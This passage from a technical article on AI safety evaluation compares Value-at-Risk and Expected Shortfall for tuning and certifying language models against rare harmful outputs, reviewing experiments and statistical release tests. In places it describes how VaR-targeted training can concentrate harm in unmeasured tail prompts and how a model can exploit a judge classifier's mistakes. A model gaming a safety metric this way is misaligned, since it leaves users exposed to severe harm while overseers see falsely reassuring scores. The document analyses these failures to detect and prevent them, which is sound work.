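Both terms have the same value, because ES is the average of VaR over the tail. The benefit comes from estimating their gradients differently. For the second term, the developer trains another network to predict quantiles of the final score from each intermediate point, such as a half-finished answer. Every sample, including the good ones, updates these predictions. An outcome above the predicted quantile at level *s* raises the prediction by a small step times *s*, and an outcome below it lowers the prediction by the same step times 1−*s*, so the prediction settles where a share *s* of outcomes lies below it.

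Luo and Delage report that, in reinforcement-learning tasks where risk-averse behaviour is easy to verify, the combination learned from much less data than the ES gradient alone and consistently beat other methods. The gain may be smaller for language models, which usually receive one score at the end of an answer. These results are not evidence for using VaR as a target, because the method averages VaR over the whole tail, so the severity of the worst answers still counts.

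### Optimising VaR

The gradient of VaR at a single level is

$$\nabla \mathrm{VaR}_p=\frac{1}{f(\mathrm{VaR}_p)}\,E\left[\,\mathbf 1\{L>\mathrm{VaR}_p\}\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\,\right]$$

where **1** is 1 for answers above VaR and 0 for the rest, and *f* is the density of scores. If a change to the model reduces the share of answers above the old VaR, VaR has to fall until a share 1−*p* lies above it again. It falls further when few scores lie nearby.

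The density is hard to estimate, but it affects only the size of the step, which the developer could set by trial and error. A more serious problem is that an answer scoring 1 has the same weight as one barely above VaR. Suppose that 12 of 1,000 answers score above 0.1 and the developer wants VaR at 0.99 to be at most 0.1. Two answers have to improve, and lowering a score from 0.11 to 0.09 helps as much as lowering one from 1 to 0.09. If making answers safer also makes them less helpful, training will tend to fix the two that lose the least helpfulness. The other ten can stay as they are or get worse. Over many rounds, this could lead a model towards the VaR-optimal position in the theorem of Embrechts and colleagues, where harm in the tail is at its maximum.

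The usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model gives little protection when training sacrifices a small share of prompts. Developers measure the drift by the KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new probability and its old one. Suppose the starting model gave a harmful answer to certain prompts once in 10,000 attempts and the tuned model always does. The divergence on those prompts is about log 10,000, or 9.2. If they make up 1% of all prompts, they add only 0.09 to the average. Chaudhary and colleagues aimed for an average drift of 6 in their experiments, so sacrificing these prompts would have added very little to it.

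If each output is marked only as harmful or not, VaR is just a pass/fail limit on the rate of harmful outputs, so its gradient is 0 almost everywhere. A developer can restore the gradient by averaging VaR over levels close to *p*, but some of those levels lie beyond *p*, so the target becomes partly ES.

### Limits instead of targets

A developer can maximise helpfulness under a limit on harm instead of minimising harm at a required level of helpfulness. The usual method subtracts a penalty from the reward, equal to a weight *λ* times the amount by which the risk exceeds its limit. The developer raises *λ* while the risk exceeds the limit and lowers *λ* otherwise.

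For ES, the choice between a target and a limit matters little in principle. If reducing ES always costs some helpfulness, the model with the lowest ES at a given helpfulness is also the most helpful model with that ES. For VaR, a limit is much easier to train on than a target, because

$$\mathrm{VaR}_p(L)\le c\quad\text{exactly when}\quad P(L>c)\le 1-p$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary harm rate that counts every answer above *c* as harmful. The developer can estimate it without finding a quantile or a density, and its gradient doesn't vanish for yes/no marks. Entesari and Fazlyab use this kind of limit to restrict how many examples may get worse during fine-tuning. But a limit doesn't remove VaR's weakness, as the earlier example with a VaR limit of 0.0101 showed.

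### A VaR limit that also limits ES

Cantelli's inequality offers a more cautious way to enforce a VaR limit. If the scores have mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, then for any positive *k*

$$P(L\ge\mu+k)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+k^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to 1−*p* and solving for *k* gives

$$\mathrm{VaR}_p\le\mu+\sigma\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

Keeping the right-hand side below the limit also keeps VaR below it. The mean and standard deviation change smoothly with the model, and every answer contributes to them.

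Cantelli's upper limit on VaR is also an upper limit on ES. In the dual form, ES is a weighted average of the scores, with a weight of 1/(1−*p*) in the tail and 0 elsewhere. The weights have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √(*p*/(1−*p*)). ES minus *μ* is the covariance between the weights and the scores, which can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. Someone who enforces a VaR limit through Cantelli's inequality therefore also enforces an ES limit, perhaps without intending to. The table compares the three numbers at *p* = 0.99.

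| Model | VaR | ES | Cantelli bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 0.02 on every prompt | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Exponential scores with mean 0.02 | 0.092 | 0.112 | 0.219 |
| Scores 1 on 0.1% of prompts, 0 on the rest | 0 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| VaR-tuned: 1 on 1% of prompts, 0.0101 on the rest | 0.0101 | 1 | 1 |

The Cantelli bound reveals the VaR-tuned model's flaw, but it limits rare failures very tightly. With yes/no marks, a limit of 0.1 on ES at 0.99 allows a harm rate of one in 1,000, while the same limit on the Cantelli bound allows only about one in 10,000. A developer may have to give up a lot of helpfulness to reach that rate, or else raise the limit.

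### When both limits lead to the same model

In finance, limits on VaR and ES sometimes lead to the same investments. An Chen, Mitja Stadje and Fangyuan Zhang proved this in *On the equivalence between Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall in non-concave optimization* (2020) for an investor whose payoff is not proportional to the portfolio's value, such as a manager who shares in gains but not in losses. This investor's objective is not concave, so they may prefer an extreme gamble to a moderate position. For any VaR limit that is not too strict, there is an ES limit that leads to the same investments, under some conditions on market prices. Basak and Shapiro had earlier found that the two limits lead to different investments when the objective is concave.

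Similarly, a VaR limit and an ES limit can produce the same language model if harmful help is all or nothing. Suppose that complete instructions for a dangerous procedure score 1 and make the model more helpful, while vague instructions add no helpfulness. Intermediate scores then bring no benefit. A VaR limit of 0 at *p* = 0.999 allows complete instructions on 0.1% of prompts, and so does an ES limit of 0.1 at *p* = 0.99. Under either limit, the most helpful model gives complete instructions on the prompts where they add the most helpfulness.

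ES is still a more stable measure of that model than VaR if those prompts become slightly more common. But in this case, users face the same harm whether the developer limited ES or VaR.

The two limits are no longer equivalent when intermediate scores are useful. If a partial answer gives most of the benefit, an ES limit of 0.1 favours mildly risky help on many prompts over complete instructions on a few. Random sampling has a similar effect when the developer takes the tail over prompts and scores each prompt by its query risk. A model that gives complete instructions one time in ten on every prompt scores 0.1 on each and provides a tenth of the added helpfulness. This meets the ES limit of 0.1 but not the VaR limit of 0. Whether the limits agree therefore depends partly on the developer's choice of unit for the tail.

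In *Risk managing tail-risk seekers* (2019), Armstrong and Brigo reached a more pessimistic conclusion about investors for whom each additional loss hurts less than the one before. In many standard market models, neither a VaR limit nor an ES limit reduces the satisfaction such an investor can achieve. The investor can accept enormous losses in extremely unlikely events if the market pays enough for bearing them. ES weights each loss by its probability, so it can stay low while the investor's income grows. Armstrong and Brigo found that a limit based on a conventional concave utility function, in which large losses hurt more than proportionally, can restrain these investors.

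If the harm score is bounded, the model can't get around an ES limit this way. With a maximum score of 1, an ES limit of 0.1 at *p* = 0.99 allows at most 0.1% of answers to score 1. A VaR limit below 1 at the same *p* still leaves 1% of answers unrestricted. The reward for helpfulness should also have an upper bound. If a reward model gave 1,000 points to certain dangerous answers, the model being trained could raise its average reward by one point by giving them on 0.1% of prompts. The transformation suggested by Wang, Nagpal and colleagues would prevent this because it makes the reward the logarithm of a probability, which is never above 0.

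### Experiments with language models

Three studies have trained language models on measures of the tail. Chaudhary and colleagues applied ES to the worst answers in each batch, and *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* trained one model that users can adjust to different tail fractions. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compared a model's whole distribution of harm scores with that of a reference model. All three used tails much larger than 1%, and none measured the tail on new kinds of prompt with a judge not used in training.

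| Study | Tail used in training | Tail measured on shifted prompts | Tail measured by an independent judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhary and colleagues | Worst 40% or 20% | Only a different share of toxic prompts | No |
| *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning* | Worst 10% to 90% | No | No, only win rates |
| Chittepu and colleagues | Worst 10% | No, only win rates | No, only win rates |

### Training on the worst answers

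Chaudhary and colleagues trained models to complete texts from their opening words. One task was to finish IMDB film reviews in a positive tone. The other two were to continue comments from Wikipedia discussion pages (the Jigsaw dataset) and web text (RealToxicityPrompts) without toxic language. The researchers used GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, for all three tasks, and also used GPT-J, with six billion, for the reviews.

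The researchers first fine-tuned each model on positive or non-toxic text so that it would already produce some good answers. In the review task with GPT-2, they ran 194 rounds of reinforcement learning with 128 answers each. The first 30 rounds used every answer. They then dropped a growing share of the best answers, until the last ten rounds used only the worst 40%. On average, training used about 73% of each batch, so the experiment tests a fairly mild emphasis on bad outcomes.

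They ran the standard RLHF algorithm on the selected answers with their full rewards, rather than weighting answers by their excess over a threshold. The algorithm compares each answer's reward with the reward it predicted, so it can reinforce the better answers within the tail. This should reduce the blindness to success.

The table compares the results with those from ordinary RLHF. Higher scores are better, and the "hardest prompts" are those whose opening text was the most negative or toxic.

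| Task and model | Prompts | Ordinary RLHF | Tail-focused RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, GPT-2 | Hardest | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Jigsaw, GPT-2 | Hardest | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 | Hardest | 2.56 | 2.83 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 | All | 4.29 | 4.58 |
| Reviews, GPT-J | Hardest | −1.51 | −1.11 |
| Reviews, GPT-J | All | 1.01 | 1.24 |

The figures for GPT-J, and those for all prompts, come from a single training run. The GPT-2 review scores varied considerably between three runs, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51.

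Fluency fell slightly. Perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns good text a higher probability, rose from 44.3 to 47.4 for GPT-2 on reviews and from 22.1 to 23.0 for GPT-J. The variety of words hardly changed. When the experimenters shrank the final tail from 40% to 20%, the average reward rose from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

Tail-focused training also improved the average, which is surprising because ordinary RLHF is supposed to maximise the average. Ordinary RLHF may not have finished improving, or the tail-focused models may have moved further from their starting point, as their higher perplexity suggests. Comparing models that had moved equally far would show how much of the gain came from the focus on the tail.

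The results are also weak evidence about rare harms. The hardest prompts were chosen in advance by their opening text, so a severe failure on an ordinary prompt is left out of their scores. The same classifier supplied the training reward and the test scores, so a model that had learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes would look safer than it was. Toxic prompts made up 30% of the training data and 50% of the test data in the two toxicity tasks, but this shift hardly affects an average over the hardest prompts alone.

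### One model for several tail fractions

A developer who trains on ES has to choose the tail fraction before training, and a hospital may want a smaller one than a game company. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning* instead makes the tail fraction an input to the model. A small network converts the fraction into a mixture of five sets of adjustments to the model's attention layers, the parts that relate words to one another. A second network learns the threshold *t* for each prompt and tail fraction. Each training update used eight prompts with 32 answers each, so a 10% tail contained about three answers per prompt.

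The experimenters trained on tail fractions of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested on 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Two of the three tasks came from Chaudhary and colleagues, and the third was to respond safely to requests from 19 categories of harm. For each test prompt, the experimenters sampled 64 answers and averaged the worst ones. The table gives results for Pythia-70M, a very small model, and for two models the experimenters trained with Chaudhary and colleagues' method, each for a single tail fraction. Higher scores are better.

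| Pythia-70M trained for | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| All fractions (adjustable) | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

On the safety task, training for the worst 10% was better even when the test counted the worst 80%. This fits the earlier suspicion that some harms can be removed with little trade-off. There may be a trade-off on the reviews, but scores varied by about 0.25 between training runs, so the difference between 0.79 and 0.89 is not reliable.

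The adjustable model did about as well as separate models trained for each tail fraction. Raising its setting from 0.16 to 0.46 lowered the score on the worst 20% of safety-task answers from 8.55 to 6.12. Describing the desired tail fraction in the prompt worked badly. The gradient with a learned threshold usually beat selecting the worst answers in each batch as a way to optimise ES.

In one example, a prompt asked Pythia-2.8B how to make a deadly poison to kill a boss. The model refused at all four settings. At 0.2 it also advised talking to the boss and looking for another job, and at 0.8 it added that any attempt should be supervised by a licensed professional. The experimenters warn that people could misuse such a setting to make a model less cautious, and they recommend restricting it to a tested range in high-stakes uses.

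The results for larger models need replication. The experimenters tested five single-fraction models at four tail fractions on three tasks. In all 60 cases, Pythia-2.8B's score equals Pythia-70M's plus a constant, which is 0.05 for safety, 0.01 for reviews and 0.005 for toxicity. Llama-3.1-8B, which they tested only on safety, scores 0.11 or 0.12 higher than Pythia-70M in all 20 cases. Separately trained models of such different sizes are unlikely to produce such regular differences, so these scores should not yet count as independent confirmation.

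For Pythia-70M, the experimenters also had Gemma, a Google model not used in training, rate the safety of answers from 0 to 10. On the safety task, separately trained models won 52% to 56% of comparisons against the adjustable model. This confirms their overall quality was similar, but a win rate doesn't measure how bad the losing answers were.

### Constraining the whole distribution

Chittepu and colleagues start from a third option beside VaR and ES, first-order stochastic dominance. It extends the earlier comparison of sorted tail scores to the whole distribution, so the new model's score must be no higher than a reference model's at every position. The developer doesn't have to agree on a severity scale or choose a level.

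Full dominance is very demanding, because a single worse position breaks it. The training method therefore uses a weaker condition. Writing *Q*(*s*) for the score at quantile *s*, it requires

$$\int_0^1 w(s)\,\left(Q_{\text{ref}}(s)-Q_{\text{new}}(s)\right)_+\,ds\ \ge\ \kappa$$

where *κ* is the required improvement and the weights *w* say which quantiles matter. Equal weights correspond to the average, weights on all quantiles above *p* to ES, and a spike at *p* to VaR.

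The formula counts improvements but not deteriorations. Suppose the reference scores 0.2 on every prompt, while the new model scores 0 on 99% of prompts and 1 on the rest. With equal weights, the improvement is 0.198, although the worst 1% has become far worse. With ES weights at 0.99, the improvement would be zero, since the tail has not improved. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds in full only if no quantile gets worse, and say that deteriorations typically approach zero by the end of training.

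The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, trained under seven sets of weights, including ES and VaR at *p* = 0.9. The baseline was Safe RLHF, an earlier method that limits only the average harm. The first column of figures gives the share of answers judged safe by the harm model used in training. The second comes from HarmBench, a public set of adversarial prompts not used in training, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini choosing the less harmful of two answers.

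| Constraint | Safe answers | HarmBench against Safe RLHF (win / tie / loss) |
|---|---|---|
| Average (Safe RLHF) | 93% | |
| Equal weights | 92% | 38% / 22% / 40% |
| ES at 0.9 | 97% | 29% / 47% / 25% |
| VaR at 0.9, smoothed | 88% | 40% / 29% / 32% |

On the familiar prompts, ES training worked better than VaR training. Over three runs, the share of safe answers varied by less than one percentage point for ES and had a standard deviation of ten points for VaR. The ES-trained model had a clearly lower ES than Safe RLHF. The VaR-trained model did no better than Safe RLHF on its own smoothed VaR measure, which Safe RLHF was not trained to reduce. These results fit the idea that the VaR gradient is hard to use, although three runs are few. Both models were less helpful than Safe RLHF, as measured by the reward model.

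The ES-trained model had no such advantage on HarmBench. Its wins exceeded its losses by about four percentage points, compared with about eight for the VaR-trained model, but the results varied between runs, in some cases by 11 points or more. Win rates also don't measure how either model behaves on its worst prompts.

The smoothing makes the comparison even less informative. To get a usable gradient, Chittepu and colleagues replaced the spike at the 0.9 quantile with a bell curve of width 0.1, which puts about 40% of its weight on quantiles above 0.9. Training therefore strongly rewarded their VaR model for reducing harm in the tail, which an exact VaR target would not do.

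### An experiment that would compare the targets directly

Chittepu and colleagues come close to the test suggested by the financial result, but they didn't change the mix of prompts by known amounts and measure how each tail changed. A direct test would train a separate model each for ES, exact VaR and the average, using the same severity scale. The models should be equally helpful and equally far from the starting model, so that differences in helpfulness or drift couldn't explain the results. The exact VaR model could be trained using the limit on *P*(*L* > *c*), which needs no smoothing.

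A level of 0.95 would keep the amount of computation reasonable. A batch of 512 answers then has about 26 in the tail, and a test with 20,000 prompts has 1,000. After training, the experimenters would use a separate set of prompts to find the types on which each model does worst. They would then make those types 10% and 50% more common in the test and have an independent judge score the answers. If the VaR-trained model fails on 5% of prompts, a 10% increase would raise that share to 5.5%, a change of about three standard errors.

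If the theorem carries over, the VaR-trained model's VaR will jump by nearly as much after the small change as after the large one, while the ES-trained model's ES will rise roughly in proportion to the size of the change. The experimenters should also compare all the models on the average and on both tail measures, because developers need to know both which score is more stable and which model does less harm.

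The helpfulness reward should vary too, with one version giving credit for complying with dangerous requests and the other giving none. VaR training creates an incentive to sacrifice prompts only in the first version. If the VaR-trained model concentrates its harm in the first version but not the second, a developer could avoid much of the problem by correcting the helpfulness reward. If it doesn't concentrate harm even in the first, ordinary training is probably too weak an optimiser for the theorem to matter much in practice.

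## Checking a tuned model before release

After tuning, the model has a low VaR or ES on the prompts used to tune it. To decide whether to release it, the developer needs a guarantee about new prompts, such as "with 95% confidence, at most one output in 1,000 scores above 0.1". Statistical methods can provide such a guarantee without assuming anything about the shape of the score distribution, but only from data that wasn't used in tuning.

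### Why tuning data cannot serve

If a model scores at most *x* on each of 2,995 independent random prompts, its developer can conclude with 95% confidence that no more than 0.1% of prompts lead to scores above *x*. If more than 0.1% did, the chance of seeing no such score in the sample would be below 0.999<sup>2995</sup>, which is just under 5%.

This reasoning fails if the prompts influenced the model. A model that has learned to refuse 2,995 particular prompts will pass the test however it behaves on others. Using the prompts only to pick a checkpoint biases the test less, but still too much. If 12 checkpoints all exceed the limit very slightly and their failures are unrelated, there is a 46% chance that at least one will pass. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) corrects for this by dividing the permitted 5% chance of error among the candidates. For 12 checkpoints,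 this raises the requirement from 2,995 clean prompts to 5,478.

The developer also has to fix the size of the test in advance. A developer who finds one score above *x* among the first 2,995 prompts might extend the test to 4,742, where one such score is acceptable. With that second chance, a model exactly at the limit would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) is an example of good practice from outside safety research. The researchers tested how reliably a model reads very long texts, and they fixed the random seeds before the run. With 299 texts, a single failure would have prevented them from certifying 99% reliability, so they planned a follow-up test with 473 texts, which allowed for one failure. They counted a text of about 43,700 events as one trial because errors within it might be related.

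Developers may already have tuned their models on public benchmarks, so prompts from those benchmarks may not be fresh. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep test prompts under controlled access and that developers register their sampling plan and decision criteria before the test.

### What a clean test guarantees

If all *n* prompts score at most *x*, the developer can be 95% confident that the share of prompts above *x* is at most *u* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, or about 3/*n*. VaR is then at most *x* at any level *p* for which 1−*p* is at least *u*. For ES, the worst case is that this unseen share scores 1 and the rest of the tail scores *x*:

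$$\mathrm{ES}_p\le x+\frac{u}{1-p}\,(1-x)$$

The table applies this at *p* = 0.999, with *x* = 0.1.

| Prompts, all scoring at most 0.1 | Share that may still score higher | Limit on VaR | Limit on ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 1 |
| 5,990 | 0.05% | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| 299,572 | 0.001% | 0.1 | 0.109 |

With 2,995 prompts, the unseen share could fill the whole tail, so ES may still be as high as 1. With about 30,000, ES is at most *x* + 0.1(1−*x*). A useful limit on ES therefore takes about ten times as many prompts as the limit on VaR, although a looser limit takes fewer.

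Bounding ES also requires a known maximum harm score. Without one, an unseen type of failure could be arbitrarily severe, and no number of clean test results would limit ES. The VaR certificate doesn't depend on the maximum.

Good models often fail such strict tests. If 0.05% of prompts score above *x*, half the permitted rate, the chance that 2,995 prompts contain none of them is only 22%. Even at a tenth of the permitted rate it is 74%. *Available Guardrails* (2026) calls the chance of passing "certificate availability" and gives a formula for planning. If *k* scores exceed *x*, the model passes when

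$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}(1-p)^i\,p^{\,n-i}\le 0.05$$

A developer who expects 0.05% of scores to exceed *x* could plan to test about 19,400 prompts and allow up to 12 scores above *x*, which gives the model about an 82% chance of passing.

Current benchmarks are much too small to check a tuned model for rare harmful outputs. The eight that Kaur reviewed have at most 2,100 prompts, so even a model that passes every prompt could still have a harm rate of 0.14%. The widely used AdvBench has 520 prompts, and a model with a harm rate of one in 1,000 would pass all of them 59% of the time. Showing that tuning improved a model can take more data than certifying it. Kaur calculates that a developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each version to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability, whereas 299 prompts with no harmful outputs are enough to certify a rate below 1%.

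The certificate must also specify its unit, such as prompts or responses. Kaur describes a test from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 in which four of 328 prompts produced a response that the judge rated more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt but reported only the number of affected prompts. Readers can therefore estimate that between 0.33% and 3.09% of prompts would be affected, but not how often a user would receive a harmful response.

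### Bounds that use every score

A clean test uses only the highest score. To limit VaR at every level at once, and ES with it, the developer can put an error band around the whole distribution. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality gives the simplest band. With probability at least 1−*δ*, the share of sampled scores below any value differs from the true share by at most

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

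The upper limit on VaR at *p* is then the sample quantile at *p* + *ε*. If *p* + *ε* exceeds 1, no such quantile exists and the only limit is the maximum score. At *p* = 0.999 and 95% confidence, getting *ε* below 0.001 takes more than 1.8 million scores, over 600 times as many as the clean test needs.

The DKW band is so loose in the tail because it has the same width everywhere, and that width has to be large enough for the median. The share of sampled scores below the median typically varies by about 0.5/√*n*, while the share below the 0.999 quantile varies by only about 0.03/√*n*.

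Berk–Jones bounds vary in width by position. For a continuous distribution, the share of the population below the *i*-th lowest of *n* scores follows a Beta(*i*, *n*−*i*+1) distribution, which is narrow when *i* is near 1 or *n*. The method sets a limit for each position, with the same small error probability at each, chosen so that all the limits hold together 95% of the time. A large-sample formula in *On the exact Berk-Jones statistics and their p-value calculation* (2013) implies that about 6,600 clean scores are enough for a useful limit on VaR at 0.999. This is about twice as many as the single clean test needs, but the Berk–Jones method also gives limits at all lower levels.

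Snell and colleagues turned these bands into limits on ES by assigning the maximum score to whatever share of the population the band leaves unaccounted for. They also introduced a truncated Berk–Jones bound, which ignores low scores that don't affect the tail and so spends less of the error allowance on them. They tested the methods on a system that recognises objects in photographs, using 500 images to choose among 500 settings. At the 0.9 level, the limits on ES were:

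| Method | Guaranteed ES | ES on test images |
|---|---|---|
| DKW | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Berk–Jones | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Truncated Berk–Jones | 0.42 | 0.21 |

The DKW limit of 1.0 is uninformative. Even the best limit was twice the ES that the experimenters then measured. In 1,000 trials, the true ES never exceeded any of the limits, although the method allows it to do so 5% of the time. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk* (Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2019) derives other limits on ES that were usually much tighter than the previous standard.

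A developer can instead put an error margin around the plug-in estimate of ES. *Distribution oblivious, risk-aware algorithms for multi-armed bandits with unbounded rewards* (2019) gives a margin for bounded scores whose size depends on *n*(1−*p*), the number of scores in the tail. With this margin, a developer needs about 950,000 prompts to guarantee that true ES at 0.999 is at most 0.1 above the estimate. The clean test needs 30,000 because it applies only when no score exceeds *x*.

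### Certifying a system prompt or an output filter

If a model fails its test, the developer may be able to fix the problem without retraining by changing the system prompt, the standing instruction that a chatbot receives before the user's message. Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Risk Control*, used the bounds of Snell and colleagues to choose a system prompt. They tried 20 on 3,500 user messages, kept those for which VaR of toxicity at 0.925 was below 0.05 with 95% confidence, and picked the most helpful of these. The most helpful of all 20 would have broken the limit.

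Conformal tail risk control, by Chen and colleagues, certifies a filter on the model's outputs. It addresses a common problem, which is that human ratings define the harm but only a machine can score every answer in use. The procedure has four steps:

1. Generate several candidate answers to each of *n* prompts, and have people rate them all.
2. For each possible cutoff *λ*, keep the answers with a machine score below *λ*. The prompt's harm score is the worst human rating among them, or 0 if none remain.
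3. Calculate an upper confidence limit on the VaR or ES of these scores for each cutoff. Choose the highest cutoff at which this limit, and the limit at every lower cutoff, is within the permitted risk.
4. In use, sample answers until one has a machine score below the chosen cutoff, or decline to answer.

Despite the rule about fresh prompts, the developer can choose the cutoff and certify it on the same data, because raising the cutoff only adds answers and so can never lower the risk. The method can choose a cutoff that is too high only if it also accepts the cutoff at which the true risk reaches the permitted level. The probability of that error is 5%, however many other cutoffs the developer tries. The developer still has to fix the model and the machine judge beforehand.

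Chen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 text openings from RealToxicityPrompts, with 40 answers to each from LLaMA 2 7B, an open model from Meta. They used 60% of the openings to choose the cutoff and the rest to check it. In place of human ratings, they used scores from a toxicity classifier called Detoxify. For the machine ratings, they used versions of Detoxify retrained on biased data. The rank correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.78. They tested levels of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, with permitted risk from 0.15 to 0.35.

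DKW, Berk–Jones, and a normal approximation that adds 1.645 standard errors to the plug-in estimate all gave confidence limits that kept ES within the permitted risk on the held-out prompts. The normal approximation came closest to using all of the permitted risk, and its advantage grew with the level. Results for VaR were similar.

An unnecessarily strict filter costs money, because the model has to produce more answers before one passes. If *a*(*x*) is the chance that an answer to prompt *x* passes, the average number of samples is

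$$\text{cost}=E\left[\frac{1}{a(x)}\right]$$

If every answer passes on half the prompts and one in ten passes on the other half, the model must generate an average of 5.5 answers to get one that passes. A few prompts with almost no acceptable answers can account for most of this average unless the model is allowed to decline them. The average fell as the machine's scores agreed better with the "human" ones.

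The levels in this experiment are far below those needed for the rare harms at issue here. Of the 6,000 prompts used to choose the cutoff, 600 have scores in the tail at 0.9, but only six would at 0.999. With 6,000 prompts, the DKW inequality gives no useful bound at levels above about 0.982.

The normal approximation would be dangerous at high levels. Its guarantee holds only as the sample grows without limit, and it assumes that scores have a continuous distribution without gaps. Suppose a model scores 1 on 0.02% of prompts and 0 on the rest, so its ES at 0.999 is 0.2. A test of 2,995 prompts has a 55% chance of containing no failure, in which case the plug-in estimate, its standard error and the supposed 95% upper limit are all 0. A developer who needs a guarantee about rare failures should therefore use the clean test or Berk–Jones, even though Berk–Jones was stricter than necessary in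 the experiment.

### When the prompts change

Chen and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only prompts from the same distribution as the data, and suggest reweighting as a possible extension. Zollo and colleagues had already tried something similar, using about 39,000 unscored red-team prompts to estimate how the mix differed from that of their 40,000 scored ordinary prompts. Their corrected limit on median toxicity for the red-team prompts was 0.0154, against a measured 0.0008. Without the correction, the limit would have been slightly too low. But a median is much easier to estimate than a tail. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) controls ES directly and builds the control into training, but it also requires test and deployment data to be interchangeable.

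*Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that adjusts the filter during use, tightening the cutoff after harmful answers and relaxing it after harmless ones. For any sequence of prompts, even one an adversary picks, Expected Shortfall (ES) over the first *T* answers exceeds its target by at most a constant divided by √*T*. In tests at levels from 0.75 to 0.9, with a simulated human judge and increasingly toxic answers, ES stayed close to the target of 0.1. A fixed filter chosen from the first 1,000 prompts was much stricter than necessary.

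The constant grows steeply with the level, so the main error term takes about 86,000 answers to fall to 0.1 at level 0.9 and about six trillion at 0.999. These are worst-case figures, and the experimental results were far better. The method also needs a trustworthy harm rating after each answer, and it reacts only after harm has occurred. It can therefore be used to monitor a released model, but the developer still needs a separate test before release.

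### Checks for a model shaped to the metric

Four checks can show whether tuning has moved harm to where VaR doesn't count it, which a VaR certificate can't do. The table shows the results the checks would give for models from earlier sections. The last column is for the case where the worst 1% of prompts have become 10% more common.

| Model | VaR at 0.99 | VaR at 0.995 | VaR at 0.999 | ES at 0.99 | VaR at 0.99 after the change |
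|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR-tuned at 0.99 | 0.010 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| VaR-tuned with a margin, at 0.998 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 1 | 0.214 | 0.018 |
| Exponential scores | 0.092 | 0.106 | 0.138 | 0.112 | 0.094 |
| ES-tuned | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

**One check is to plot VaR at levels beyond *p*.** A smooth rise, as with the exponential scores, is normal. The model fails the check if VaR jumps just beyond the level used in tuning and the untuned model had no such jump. A jump alone proves little, because a judge with only a few grades produces one in any model. If the cause is unclear, the developer can tune again at another level and see whether the jump moves with it. Locating the jump takes plenty of data. When a model produces harmful output on exactly 1% of prompts, a sample of 1,000 can easily put the jump anywhere from 0.984 to 0.996, while 100,000 prompts locate it to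 within about 0.0006.

The release check should report ES beside VaR. A model fails most clearly when tuning lowers its VaR but its ES stays the same or rises, because the worst cases have then not improved. It also fails if its ES is above a limit set before the test, even if its VaR is low. This check catches the model tuned with a margin, whose VaR at 0.99 and 0.995 looks excellent.

The developer should recompute Expected Shortfall (ES) and Value-at-Risk (VaR) under small changes in the prompt mix. To do this without generating new outputs, the developer reweights the existing scores to make each type of prompt 10% more common in turn. ES can rise by at most 10% under such a change. If VaR rises several-fold, the model fails the check. The margin-tuned model passes, so the developer should also try larger changes, up to the largest that seems plausible in use.

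Rewording prompts is a useful additional check, but it requires generating new outputs. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) recommends comparing a model's responses before release under close variations of a prompt, changes in demographic details and stress scenarios. It treats a material change in the responses as a warning sign, but acknowledges that developers may not know all the relevant variations until the model is in use.

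To compare perceived with actual risk, the developer draws new prompts, if possible from a beta test, and has a judge not used in tuning score the outputs. The model fails if either ES or VaR is higher than in tuning by more than sampling error can explain. Plug-in VaR is a poor guide here because, on 1,000 new prompts, the VaR-tuned model would reproduce its low value 58% of the time. The 95% certificate is much harder to pass by luck. At *p* = 0.99, it allows at most four scores above *x* among 1,000 prompts, and this model would meet that condition only 3% of the time. But a model that scores 1 on 0.3% of prompts would pass about 82% of the time, so the certificate can't replace the check on ES.

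### Training on ES and certifying a VaR limit

A developer can use ES for training and VaR for certification. ES counts the severity of the worst outputs, so moving harm further into the tail doesn't improve the training objective. Checking a VaR limit takes about a tenth of the data needed to check an ES limit. It can also be done without knowing the maximum severity, and it requires agreement on only one borderline output. The theorem of Embrechts and colleagues concerns positions chosen to minimise VaR, so it is not an argument against a VaR limit on a model that the developer tuned for something else.

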